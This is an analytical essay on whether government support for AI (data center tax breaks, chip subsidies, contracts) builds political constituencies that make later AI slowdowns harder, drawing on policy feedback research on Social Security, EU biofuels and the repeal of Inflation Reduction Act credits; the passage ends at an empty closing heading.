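# Policy feedback, sunk investment and how durable AI commitments are

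## The argument that AI spending makes later slowdowns harder

Governments cover part of the cost of artificial intelligence (AI). They exempt computing equipment from tax, subsidize chip factories, buy supercomputers for researchers and sign contracts with AI companies. This support may make AI harder to slow down later, because the companies, workers and towns that gain from AI spending have a reason to protect it and may oppose a government that tries to slow AI down. Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy affects the politics that decide its future.

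Virginia is the largest data center market in the world. In 2010, when state lawmakers first exempted data centers from sales tax on their equipment, they expected to give up about $2.1 million a year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a policy research group in Richmond. When they renewed the exemption in 2016, the forecast for the 2021 budget year was $56.6 million. The institute puts the cost for the 2025 budget year at $1.9 billion. Bloomberg Government puts it at $1.6 billion, perhaps because its figure leaves out local taxes.

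The tax savings go to the companies that own data centers or fill them with servers. These companies are represented by the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the coalition was defending the tax breaks across the country as states reconsidered them. In Virginia, lawmakers had called a special session to decide whether to phase out the exemption. TribLive reported that in Pennsylvania, the coalition's Dan Diorio argued that ending the exemption would turn investors away because most states offer a similar one. By that reasoning, each state's tax break gives other states a reason to keep theirs. Construction firms, landowners and county treasuries can also gain, though less directly, when a data center is built.

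### Commitments to build and commitments to restrain

Virginia's exemption, which commits the state to building, is an example of an AI commitment, meaning a public promise, law, subsidy or contract intended to bind later decisions about AI. Other commitments are meant to restrain AI development. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to help build its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), interpreted the difference as a sign of pressure from investors, who want new models quickly.

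Durability is how likely a commitment is to survive a change of government, evidence or public mood. Anthropic can shorten its wait with an announcement, whereas ending Virginia's exemption takes a vote of the legislature. If promises to build usually outlast promises to restrain in this way, policy will drift toward building even when nobody has decided that it should. But durability is not always good, since a restraint that outlives the reasons for it also does harm.

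### Chips, training and inference

AI runs on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Chip factories print microscopic circuits onto discs of silicon, and only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips. The chips go into data centers, where they do two different jobs.

To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its outputs are good. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a single frontier training run costs about $500 million in computing alone, and one for the next generation is projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

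A few GPUs can serve only a few users at a time, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has around a billion, so serving them (inference) takes a lot of computing. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference that year. The large training runs that produce finished models took a small share of R&D computing at the three companies Epoch AI examined.

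### The main forms of public support

Tax relief is the form that reaches the most data centers in the United States, but governments also pay for AI more directly.

- Between 38 and 40 US states offer data centers some relief from sales or property tax, according to Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. Texas gave up more than $1 billion this way in fiscal 2025, after a first estimate of $130 million.
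- Under a federal law of 2025, companies can deduct 100 percent of the cost of servers and networking gear from their taxable income in the first year, rather than spreading it over several.
- The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage companies to build chip factories in the United States.
- Some governments buy computing for public use. Britain put £225 million into Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened to researchers in 2025.
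- Governments are also customers. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers.

The tax figures are rough. For Georgia, Bloomberg Government reported an annual cost of $625 million, while Robinson, drawing on the governor's budget office, gives $2.5 billion in state and local revenue for 2026. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that the exemptions aren't support at all, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax and the data center rules merely extend that treatment. For the political argument, the label matters less than the money, because a company that saves $100 million has the same reason to defend the rule whatever it is called.

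### Kinds of slowdown and who would lose from each

A slowdown is any policy that deliberately delays or limits AI development. Current proposals differ widely in what they would stop, and so in whom they would hurt.

Anthropic's 14-day rule is a mild example of a wait between models. It covers only the use of a new model to improve future ones, so Anthropic need not withhold the model from paying customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes writing similar speed limits into law but calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

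A cap on training runs forbids training that uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single elementary calculations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose proposed limit is at the strict end of that range, estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 1,600 chips for a week, and 10²⁷ would occupy 1.6 million, nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Lowering the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore increase the number of developers it binds from a handful to many.

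The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, drafted by Senator Bernie Sanders (2026), would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on issues including the safety of AI products, job losses and electricity bills. The draft covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Existing sites could keep operating, and the moratorium would not stop their owners from training new models there. A separate clause would block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, so chip makers would lose customers abroad as well as at home.

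*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw any AI system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Violators would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, or up to 20 years in prison.

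| Slowdown | Beneficiaries who would lose | Beneficiaries who would lose little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wait between models | Leading developers and their shareholders, since each new generation would arrive later | Chip makers, data center owners, construction workers, local governments, users of existing models |
| Cap on training runs | Developers above the limit; investors who paid for continued progress; chip makers and cloud companies that expected to supply larger runs | Users of existing models; owners of data centers busy with inference; towns that already collect tax from them |
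| Halt to data center construction | Builders and their workers; chip makers; landowners and towns awaiting a project; developers short of computing | Owners of finished data centers, who could charge more for scarce capacity |
| Ban on superintelligence | Frontier developers and their shareholders; under a broad reading of the definition, users of today's general-purpose models | Makers and users of narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, and the data centers that run them |

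A training cap would leave most of the world's AI chips in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, to models that anyone can download, and to systems that choose what appears in social media feeds. If all five divided their computing power as OpenAI did, frontier R&D used less than a quarter of the world total, and a cap would affect only part of that share. Barnett would let existing models keep running partly because this makes restraint politically easier.

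That small share may grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing, grow a third faster than everyone else, and hold about 80 percent within five years. Present use also understates how much companies have committed in expectation of future demand. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments by six of the largest cloud and technology companies, much of it for AI infrastructure, and roughly as much again in lease obligations. A cap would leave today's chips in use but reduce the future demand that companies signed those contracts to meet.

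### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Spending on AI creates groups that gain from it.
2. These groups know where their gains come from, and they organize to protect them.
3. They outweigh the people who bear the costs.
4. A slowdown would hit what they want to protect.
5. Money already spent makes stopping costlier than it would have been at the start.

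Conclusion: a government that supports AI now makes later slowdowns politically costly.

The argument depends on constituencies, meaning groups that gain from a policy, know that they gain, and can act politically to keep it. An electrician who wires a data center may credit the employer or a good economy for the work and never think of the sales tax code. Traceability is how easily people can link an outcome they notice to a policy, and the policy to someone they can credit or blame. A company with a tax department can make these links far more easily than the electrician can.

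Political influence depends partly on how widely gains and losses are spread. Virginia's $1.6 billion in forgone tax revenue comes to roughly $180 per resident, which is too little for most people to organize over, while a comparatively small number of companies shares the whole sum. But residents who blame a data center for higher electricity bills also bear a cost, and a monthly bill is harder to overlook than lost tax revenue.

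Whether a slowdown would threaten what beneficiaries want to protect depends on the slowdown and the beneficiary. A construction union could lose a lot from a halt to building but almost nothing from a 14-day wait between models. A developer racing to release its next model could well lose more from the wait than from the halt, if it already has the computing power it needs.

The argument from sunk costs, meaning spending that nobody can recover, would apply even if no lobby existed. Halting a project before construction starts only cancels a plan, but halting it after it is built may idle a working building that costs far less to run than it did to build. Officials who approved the project would then have to explain the waste.

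Together the premises describe self-reinforcing feedback, in which a policy's own effects make it harder to cut or easier to expand. Barnett has a related worry that governments could lose the option to restrain AI, for reasons that include society's dependence on it and the influence of AI companies. A policy can also create self-undermining feedback by strengthening the pressure to cut or end it, and some states have already begun to withdraw their data center exemptions.

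The same reasoning offers some hope, because if spending on AI creates defenders of AI, oversight may create defenders of oversight. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Such a law would sustain a profession of evaluators whose jobs depended on it. Sanders's draft moratorium would, once construction resumed, let affected communities approve or reject new data centers and would require union jobs at prevailing wages. Town councils and unions would then have something to lose if a later Congress repealed those conditions. But to protect the oversight, these groups would have to recognize that they benefited from it and organize against companies that would rather be rid of it.

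## How a policy changes the politics that follow it

The idea that policies reshape politics began with a 1935 study of tariffs, in which the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics." *Durable by Design?* (Jordan and Moore 2020), a study of European climate policy, reproduces the passage in which he explained how. A tariff helps certain industries grow, and because they depend on it, they become "the fighting legions behind the policy." Those who lose from the tariff adapt, run out of money to fight it or go out of business. Political scientists have asked for decades, mostly about pensions and other social programs, whether the groups that gain from a policy will recognize that they gain and organize to defend it.

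Theda Skocpol found a similar pattern in the pensions the US government paid Union veterans after the Civil War. As Congress expanded the pensions, the bureau that ran them grew into one of the largest federal agencies and lobbied for further expansion. The Grand Army of the Republic, the veterans' main organization, gained members and set up a committee in Washington to press for better pensions. But politicians also used the pensions to reward their supporters, and the program became known for corruption. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, credits Skocpol with showing that this early program held back universal pensions in the United States for decades.

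### Resources and interpretation

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, grouped cases like these under two mechanisms. Policies provide resources and incentives, as well as information that influences how people interpret politics. Both can affect government officials, interest groups and the general public.

A new program gives officials a budget, staff and experience, which make the next program easier to run. It can also give interest groups money and members. The economist Mancur Olson even credited the government with creating the Farm Bureau, the main lobby for American farmers. People may gain income, education or free time from a program, which make political activity easier. They also make plans around a policy, which can protect it even if nobody lobbies for it. Social Security, the federal pension program, uses the taxes of today's workers to pay today's pensioners. Replacing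 it with personal savings accounts would make one generation pay for both current pensioners and its own retirement. Pierson calls such obstacles lock-in effects.

Policies also change politics through what people learn from them. Officials learn from existing programs what seems to succeed, and they often extend or amend those programs before considering anything new. Companies may discover what a law will cost them only after it takes effect. Leah Stokes, who studied clean energy laws in US states, calls this the "fog of enactment". In her study, utilities and fossil fuel companies came to attack laws they had earlier ignored or underestimated.

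A policy's effect on public attitudes depends largely on how the program treats people. Joe Soss found that recipients of cash welfare, whose caseworkers had wide discretion over their benefits, came to see government in general as arbitrary. People on disability insurance also dealt with a complicated program, but it followed rules, and they saw government as responsive.

### How Social Security gained its defenders

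Older Americans were once the least politically active age group and became the most active. Campbell argues that Social Security, which Congress created in 1935, helped cause this change. The pension gave older people money to donate and, by making retirement affordable, time to campaign. It also gave them a reason to follow politics, since it provides over half of their income on average and nearly all the income of the poorest two-fifths. And it made them an identifiable group that parties and lobbies could recruit. AARP grew alongside Social Security and is now one of the most powerful interest groups in the country.

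When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare (public health insurance for older people) in the 1980s and 1990s, older people responded with surges of letters to their representatives. No other age group did so, and the letters helped defeat the cuts.

Richer people are usually more active in politics, but poorer pensioners are more likely than richer ones to vote, write letters and donate with Social Security in mind. Wealth and education therefore can't easily explain this activity. The pattern is what one would expect if pensioners acted because they depend on the program.

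During the Second World War, Social Security still had too few beneficiaries to protect it, and opponents inside and outside the government wanted to cut it back. The officials who ran it defended it instead. President Franklin Roosevelt had also expected that workers who paid into the program would feel they had earned their pensions, and that this would make the program impossible to dismantle. A young program may therefore have to rely on its own agency, or on the way it is financed, for protection until its beneficiaries can defend it.

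### How European biofuel policy lost support

The European Union's (EU) support for biofuels, fuels made from plants and other organic matter, is an example of policy feedback working against the policy that produced it. In 2003 the EU told its member states to set targets for using biofuels in transport, and suggested a share of 2 percent by 2005. The policy was meant to reduce dependence on imported oil, raise farmers' incomes and lower greenhouse gas emissions.

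Jordan and Moore found little record of biofuel producers taking part in the drafting of the 2003 law. Ten years later the producers were a €15 billion industry. Farmers had gained too. The area of oilseed rape harvested in the EU rose by 78 percent between 2003 and 2010, according to Rothamsted Research, a British agricultural institute. Like Schattschneider's tariff, the policy had built up an industry that depended on it. In 2009 the EU went further and set a binding target of 10 percent renewable energy in transport by 2020.

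By then, evidence of a serious side effect was accumulating. When farmland goes to fuel crops, people clear forest or grassland elsewhere to replace the lost food, and the clearing releases carbon. The 2009 law instructed the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to report on the problem by 2010. According to Transport & Environment's *Seven years’ biofuels deliberations teaches us ‘put quality before quantity’*, the research showed that many biofuels did the climate more harm than good, especially biodiesel, which made up 70 percent of the biofuel used in the EU. Transport & Environment is a campaign group that had criticized the policy since its drafting, but the Commission did change course, proposing in October 2012 to limit biofuels from food crops to 5 percent of transport energy.

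The EU had adopted its first biofuels law about 18 months after the Commission proposed it. This one took nearly three years, and the final limit was 7 percent, as Transport & Environment's *Biodiesel 80% worse for climate than fossil diesel* records. The delay and the looser limit suggest that producers still had influence. The EU also said it would stop supporting these fuels after 2020, although a 2018 law let them keep a capped share of the market and set a separate target for newer biofuels.

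*Policy Feedback and Self-Reinforcing and Self-Undermining Processes in EU Biofuels Policy* (Skogstad, 2017) traces both the policy's growth and its retreat partly to the variety of reasons the EU gave for it. The policy promised something to farmers, energy planners and environmentalists, which broadened its support. But when a policy is justified partly by its benefits to the climate, evidence that it harms the climate can drive supporters away. Skogstad also stresses that the EU's procedures slow any retreat, because several institutions must agree before a law can change, but that scheduled reviews give critics regular opportunities to use new evidence.

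### Why policies undermine themselves

Political scientists have described three ways a policy can undermine itself. It may impose unforeseen losses on groups that are already organized, as the clean energy laws did to utilities. It may give politicians something to campaign against, because voters mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Or it may cause enough dissatisfaction that people look for an alternative and find one.

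An unpopular policy can last a long time if there is no alternative. *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining* examines a Danish rule against nitrogen pollution that drew criticism for years. The government abandoned it once a workable replacement was available. In 2017, by contrast, Republicans in Congress failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, largely because they couldn't agree on a replacement that would not leave at least 20 million Americans without coverage.

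### Five families of mechanism

Later research has extended Pierson's scheme into five families of mechanism, each of which can sustain a policy or undermine it.

| Family | How it can sustain a policy | How it can undermine a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic returns | People and companies have paid to adapt, and switching would cost them again | The policy's returns shrink, or switching is cheap |
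| Sociopolitical | Organized groups gain, or the wider public approves | Organized groups lose, or the original supporters split |
| Informational | Busy officials leave a policy alone if it seems to work | A crisis forces officials to pay attention, or a better option appears |
| Fiscal | The program has its own source of revenue | The revenue runs short, or rising costs alarm budget officials |
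| State capacity | A capable agency runs the program and argues for it | The agency lacks the means or the will, and fails publicly |

Several of these effects can operate at once and in opposite directions. Older Americans have protected Medicare from most visible cuts. But its costs rose so fast after 1965 that its designers could not carry out their plan to extend public insurance step by step to everyone. Supporters can also drift apart once they have won, a danger Eric Patashnik emphasizes in his work on why reforms last.

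State capacity matters especially for tax breaks. Jake Haselswerdt found that Congress is more likely to eliminate an old tax break than an old spending program. He suggests that this is partly because spending programs have large staffs with contacts in Congress, while Treasury officials tend to dislike tax breaks. If the same is true in the states, data center exemptions have few supporters inside government and depend heavily on outside defenders such as the Data Center Coalition.

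### Traceability and hidden benefits

Feedback varies in strength, speed and duration as well as direction. It may stay within one program or spread to others, and the policy's designers may or may not have intended it.

A policy's effect on later politics also depends on traceability, meaning how easily people can connect the policy's effects to the politicians responsible. Politicians try to raise or lower traceability to suit themselves. In 2020 President Trump insisted on having his name on the government's pandemic relief checks. Legislators who raise the pension age often delay the change for many years, so that few people remember who voted for it when it takes effect.

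Tax breaks are usually hard to trace. Suzanne Mettler found that people who claim tax credits for child care or college tuition don't recognize them as government benefits, so the credits do less than direct payments to make recipients attentive to government. She calls such policies the submerged state and argues that they strengthen the powerful interests and intermediaries that benefit from them. Obscurity may protect a tax break for companies, at least until someone publicizes its cost.

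### A checklist for strong feedback

Six questions help to predict whether a policy will create its own defenders. Most of the evidence comes from Campbell's review.

- Is the benefit large? The Family and Medical Leave Act entitles American workers to 12 weeks of leave, but without pay. Few can afford to take it, and no constituency has formed to expand it.
- Is it visible? People who received statements of their future Social Security pensions knew more about the program, and had more confidence in it, than people who did not.
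- Can recipients trace it to the government? The Affordable Care Act lets people under 26 stay on their parents' health insurance. Many do, but the provision didn't raise turnout among young voters, perhaps because the insurance comes from a private company and the parents pay for it.
- Does it arrive early? In 2003 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare. Coverage began without a wait for revenue to build up, most older people used it, and a constituency formed. An earlier expansion had charged older people for protection against very high medical bills, which few of them expected to face, and they persuaded Congress to repeal it.
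- Are the recipients organized, or at least easy to organize? People who live near one another, or can identify one another, find it easier to act together.
- Do they stay put? A student who lobbies for better loans will probably have graduated before they arrive, whereas a pensioner can expect to benefit for life.

An early benefit also matters because a policy's opponents may take power before a constituency has formed. Opponents of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy, took power less than three years after Congress passed it.

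This evidence comes mainly from programs for individuals, so it needs some adjustment for companies. For example, a company that can easily build its next data center elsewhere has less reason to fight for one state's exemption, but it can threaten to leave, which a pensioner usually can't.

In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler followed the same group of Americans as the Affordable Care Act took effect. They argue that a policy's burdens affect public opinion as its benefits do, and that party loyalty and distrust of government can offset either. A cost that is large, visible, early and traceable to the policy should therefore create opponents, especially if it falls on organized people who have no plans to move.

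### The difficulty of proving feedback

A policy can meet every condition on this list and survive for decades for reasons other than feedback. Suppose truckers in one country are powerful enough to win a fuel tax reserved for building roads, while truckers in another are not. Thirty years later, the first country is still building more roads. The reserved tax may be the reason, but perhaps the truckers have just stayed powerful.

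Virginia's data center exemption raises the same doubt. The state may have renewed it in 2016 because the exemption had built up an industry able to defend it, or because large technology companies had enough influence from the start to win the exemption and keep it. The case for feedback is stronger when a group was weak or absent before the policy and active afterward, as European biofuel producers were.

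Evidence is firmer when chance decides who receives a benefit. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that winning the lottery raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7 percent, though the effect soon faded. States don't assign data center exemptions by lottery, so evidence about AI spending will be weaker.

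Researchers have also tended to study policies that lasted, which makes feedback look more reliable than it is. Campbell gives the example of banks that earned fees as middlemen for federal student loans. They protected the arrangement for decades with lobbying and campaign donations. Then the financial crisis of 2008 discredited them, and Congress cut them out in 2010. In 2007, the program would have looked like a clear case of self-reinforcing feedback.

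Campbell adds that many studies "show the feed but not the back." They establish that a policy changed people's attitudes or behavior, and then assume that this affected what the government did next. To show that AI spending makes a slowdown harder, a researcher has to find both companies, workers or towns that have gained from the spending and oppose a slowdown, and a vote, veto or budget decision that would have gone the other way without them.

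## Whether local benefits create defenders: the US clean energy subsidies

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits to companies that generate clean electricity or make the equipment for it, and to people who buy electric cars. Its backers hoped policy feedback would protect it. They expected many of the new factories to go to Republican districts, whose representatives would then defend the credits. Bharat Ramamurti, an economic adviser in the Biden White House, said officials had wanted to create "the maximum political constituency" for the program (Olorunnipa, *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*). In December 2024 Biden predicted that undoing the investments would be "politically costly and economically unsound." Seven months later President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that ended many of the credits early.

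The US clean energy subsidies are the closest recent test of the first two premises of the argument about AI, which are that spending creates beneficiaries and that those beneficiaries recognize and defend the source of their gains.

### Where the money went and how its representatives voted

Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, counted $421 billion of private clean energy investment announced by September 2024, of which $327 billion was due to go to Republican districts and $95 billion to Democratic ones. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes 85 percent of the investment but only 68 percent of the jobs to Republican districts. Brookings' *The Bidenomics investment boom in red America* reports that counties that voted for Trump in 2024 produce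 about 37 percent of national output but had attracted over 73 percent of announced investment in clean energy, chips and similar industries since 2021.

Their representatives voted for the repeal anyway. Olorunnipa reported that Republicans held 17 of the 20 districts due to gain most from the credit for clean energy manufacturing, and that all 17 backed Trump's bill. The House passed the final version by 218 to 214. Axios' *House passes Trump's "big, beautiful bill" after stamping out GOP rebellion* (2025) reported that only two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick, voted against it. Neither is among the 25 Republicans whose districts had attracted the most investment. If two more Republicans had voted against the bill, it would have failed on a tie.

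Mihan and Fankhauser, of Oxford, had named 32 Republicans who might resist a large-scale repeal. Fourteen of them had signed a letter in August 2024 asking the Speaker of the House to keep the credits. Mihan and Fankhauser chose the other 18 by scoring members on the investment in their districts, how contested their seats were and how they had voted on the environment. They thought the law would probably survive in amended form because the Republican majority was so thin.

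Thirty-one of the 32 voted for the bill. The exception was Fitzpatrick, who was on the list because of his environmental record. The authors had found no investment in his district. In *Fitzpatrick Statement on Senate Amendment to H.R. 1* (2025), he objected mainly to the Senate's changes to Medicaid. He had voted in May for an earlier version that would have phased out the clean energy credits faster, so his vote in July is hardly evidence that local benefits create defenders.

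The forecast was more accurate about the content of the law than about the votes. Mihan and Fankhauser expected Republicans to end the credits for electric cars and leave many others in place. They also warned that party leaders might get even the letter's signers to vote with the party.

The money had so little effect partly because 23 of the 25 Republicans with the most investment held seats that analysts rated safe. The main electoral threat to such members is a primary challenge from another Republican, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Economic Policy Shift as House Passes Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Trump threatened holdouts with one. Trump repeatedly attacked Senator Thom Tillis in public after Tillis raised concerns about Medicaid and about energy projects in North Carolina, and Tillis announced that he would not run again. The credits were also only one part of a $3.4 trillion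 package, so a Republican who wanted to save them had to vote against the party's tax cuts as well.

### What voters noticed and whom they credited

Several researchers have tested whether the law's investment affected the 2024 elections. In *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth*, Miao, Finnegan and Andersson (2026) compared how the vote changed in counties that received investment because of the law with how it changed in counties that received none (a difference-in-differences design). They weighted the second group to resemble the first, and found no consistent reward or punishment for Democrats across presidential, congressional and gubernatorial races. They add that avoiding punishment was something of an achievement, because voters have punished other governments for major climate reforms.

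Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd reached a similar result in *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. They compared the presidential vote in counties that gained clean energy factories under Biden with the vote in similar counties that did not. They ran three statistical models on each of three sets of counties, and all nine estimates of the difference were close to zero.

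Even if the average effect was zero, Democrats could have gained votes in some places. Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, found that investment moved the vote 2 to 3 percentage points toward Democrats in counties exposed both to import competition and to the costs of cutting emissions. Splitting a sample into groups can produce apparent effects by chance, but Pike found the same pattern in a survey that followed individual voters. Even in these counties, the effect faded with distance from the factory.

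These studies test the argument only indirectly, because a voter could support Trump over inflation or immigration and still want the local battery plant to keep its subsidy. But the voter has to know about the subsidy to defend it.

In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) therefore tested traceability itself. They surveyed 5,026 Americans in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new clean energy projects. The fifth who lived nearest were about 6 percentage points more likely than the farthest fifth to have noticed a project, but no more likely to hold the Biden administration responsible for it. Nationally, 41 percent of people thought Biden was responsible for new projects in their state, 8 points below the share who credited their governor.

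The researchers also collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors spoke about roughly two-thirds of them and the Biden administration about half. Companies thanked a wide range of people but mentioned governors and local officials most often, perhaps because they need to work with whoever is in office. When Gazmararian visited a new battery plant in Weirton, West Virginia, and asked a local politician who was responsible for it, the politician laughed and named Baby Dog, the governor's pet, which attended ribbon-cuttings. Gazmararian tells this story in a Heatmap interview, *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, where he also warns against concluding that Biden should simply have claimed more credit. Putting a Democratic president's name on a factory in a Republican town might have reduced local support for it.

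*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026) offers more favorable evidence for the strategy. The law paid larger credits for wind, solar and similar projects in areas that had relied on fossil fuel jobs and had unemployment at or above the national average. Balkir compared these areas with fossil fuel areas with lower unemployment. Renewable capacity grew 33 percent more in the favored areas, or 11 percent more excluding projects that companies had already planned. Construction wages rose by about 7 percent relative to the other areas. Support for requiring a minimum share of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points, and by 10.5 points among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party.

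The spending therefore created gains, and some people living nearby became more supportive of renewable energy. But Zikai Li compared places that narrowly qualified for the same larger credits with places that narrowly missed, and estimated that the credits lowered the Democratic vote by about 0.4 percentage points in 2024. The change in attitudes also didn't stop Republicans in Congress from voting almost unanimously for the repeal. Moreover, Balkir's survey question was about state rules on renewable energy, which people can favor without knowing or caring about a federal tax credit.

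### Two battery plants

Bergquist and Shepherd's interviews help explain why so few people defended the credits. The two researchers visited two battery plants that Ford was building, one near Marshall, Michigan, and one in Hardin County, Kentucky, where Ford's partner was the Korean company SK On. Ford expected the Michigan plant to employ 1,700 people and the Kentucky plant 5,000, or one job for every 22 residents of Hardin County. Almost everyone they interviewed considered the jobs an important benefit.

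Most of the people who would hold those jobs did not live there yet, and local officials expected recruitment to be one of their main difficulties. So before the plants opened, there was no large group of workers to organize. Construction workers and electricians arrived earlier, and the building trades unions grew. Their members came to county meetings to support the Michigan plant. But they were few in a farming area, and because they move from site to site, they tend to be more loyal to the union that finds them work than to any one project.

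People who disliked the Michigan plant already lived beside it. In August 2024, three candidates for the Marshall Township board campaigned against the incumbents' support for the project, citing its appearance and environmental effects, and won by wide margins. Nothing similar happened in Kentucky. The state had bought the land more than two decades earlier, and the community around the site had no elected government of its own, so opponents had no local decision to fight or official to vote out.

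Local leaders mostly credited the states, which had helped buy land, connected the sites to infrastructure and offered the companies incentives. Few saw federal money as essential. Union leaders in the building trades were the exception. One worried that ending the credits for car buyers would kill the electric vehicle industry, and another had trouble persuading members that Trump would reverse policies that benefited them. Politicians did little to show voters the link between federal money and the plants. Tim Walberg, the Republican who represents Marshall, did not acknowledge the plant when Ford announced it and later criticized federal support for electric vehicles.

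Many people also believed the plants were safe whatever Congress did, because the companies had already spent too much to turn back. "No taking away incentives is going to change that," local leaders told the researchers. In December 2025, about three months after the credits for car buyers ended, Ford announced it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many workers in Kentucky.

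This complicates the fifth premise of the AI argument, which is that money already spent makes stopping more expensive. If people expect the money already spent on a project to protect it, they have less reason to defend it themselves.

### What survived, and whether organized industry explains it

Congress repealed only some of the subsidies. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Energy Winners and Losers in the One Big Beautiful Bill* and Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) show how uneven the cuts were.

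| Activity | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Buying electric vehicles | Ended the credits after September 30, 2025 |
| Wind and solar power | Required projects begun after July 4, 2026 to be running before 2028 |
| Making wind turbine parts | Ended the credit for parts sold after 2027 |
| Making batteries | Kept a credit into the 2030s |
| Nuclear power | Kept the credits and made more plants eligible for a bonus |
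| Capturing carbon dioxide | Raised the credit for using the gas to extract oil |
| Biofuels | Extended the credit from 2027 to 2029 |

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research group, notes that the remaining credits are still likely to cost about three times what Congress's tax analysts first estimated for the whole set, because far more companies claimed them than the analysts expected.

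Many of the surviving subsidies had organized industries behind them. Oil companies gained from the change to the carbon capture credit, which the Senate Budget Committee's *One Big Fossil Fuel Handout* puts at $14.2 billion in lost revenue over ten years. Corn growers and ethanol producers gained from the biofuel extension. But organization can't be the whole explanation, because wind and solar companies were organized too. The main wind credit dates from 1992 and the main solar credit from 1978, so both industries had decades to build a lobby, and they still lost. Nuclear power, oil and biofuels also had the goodwill of the party in power, which wind and solar lacked. Trump had called green tax credits "largely a giant SCAM" and singled out wind and solar for cuts.

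Industry and local interests had more success in shaping the terms of the repeal. The Senate gave wind and solar projects longer to qualify than the House had wanted. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the Senate also dropped a new tax on future wind and solar projects after several moderate senators objected. The surviving battery credit may be the best sign that new factories in Republican districts had some influence, although a factory that keeps its own subsidy can still lose business when its customers lose theirs.

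Defenders of the strategy can also argue that it had too little time to work. Congress voted less than three years after the law passed, when many projects had not started construction. The Affordable Care Act had been law for seven years when Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, and by then millions of people had insurance they could lose. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that an earlier start would have helped at the two plants, because both states had been trying to attract car makers for decades and Ford had announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law passed. The age of the wind and solar credits is another reason to doubt that more time would have helped. Still, neither point rules out that a town would defend a factory after ten years of wages and tax revenue.

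Local clean energy interests have changed votes in Congress at least once. In 2023 the House voted on overturning Biden's delay of new tariffs on solar panels. The tariffs would help American factories that competed with imports but hurt companies that installed imported panels. Twelve Democrats broke with Biden and voted for the tariffs. Nathan Mariano, writing for CSIS, found that each solar factory in a district more than doubled the likelihood that its Democratic representative would do so. Mariano suggests that defecting was easier because the solar industry was divided and the vote concerned a single issue. In 2025, by contrast, a Republican who defected would have held up the president's whole agenda.

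### What carries over to AI spending

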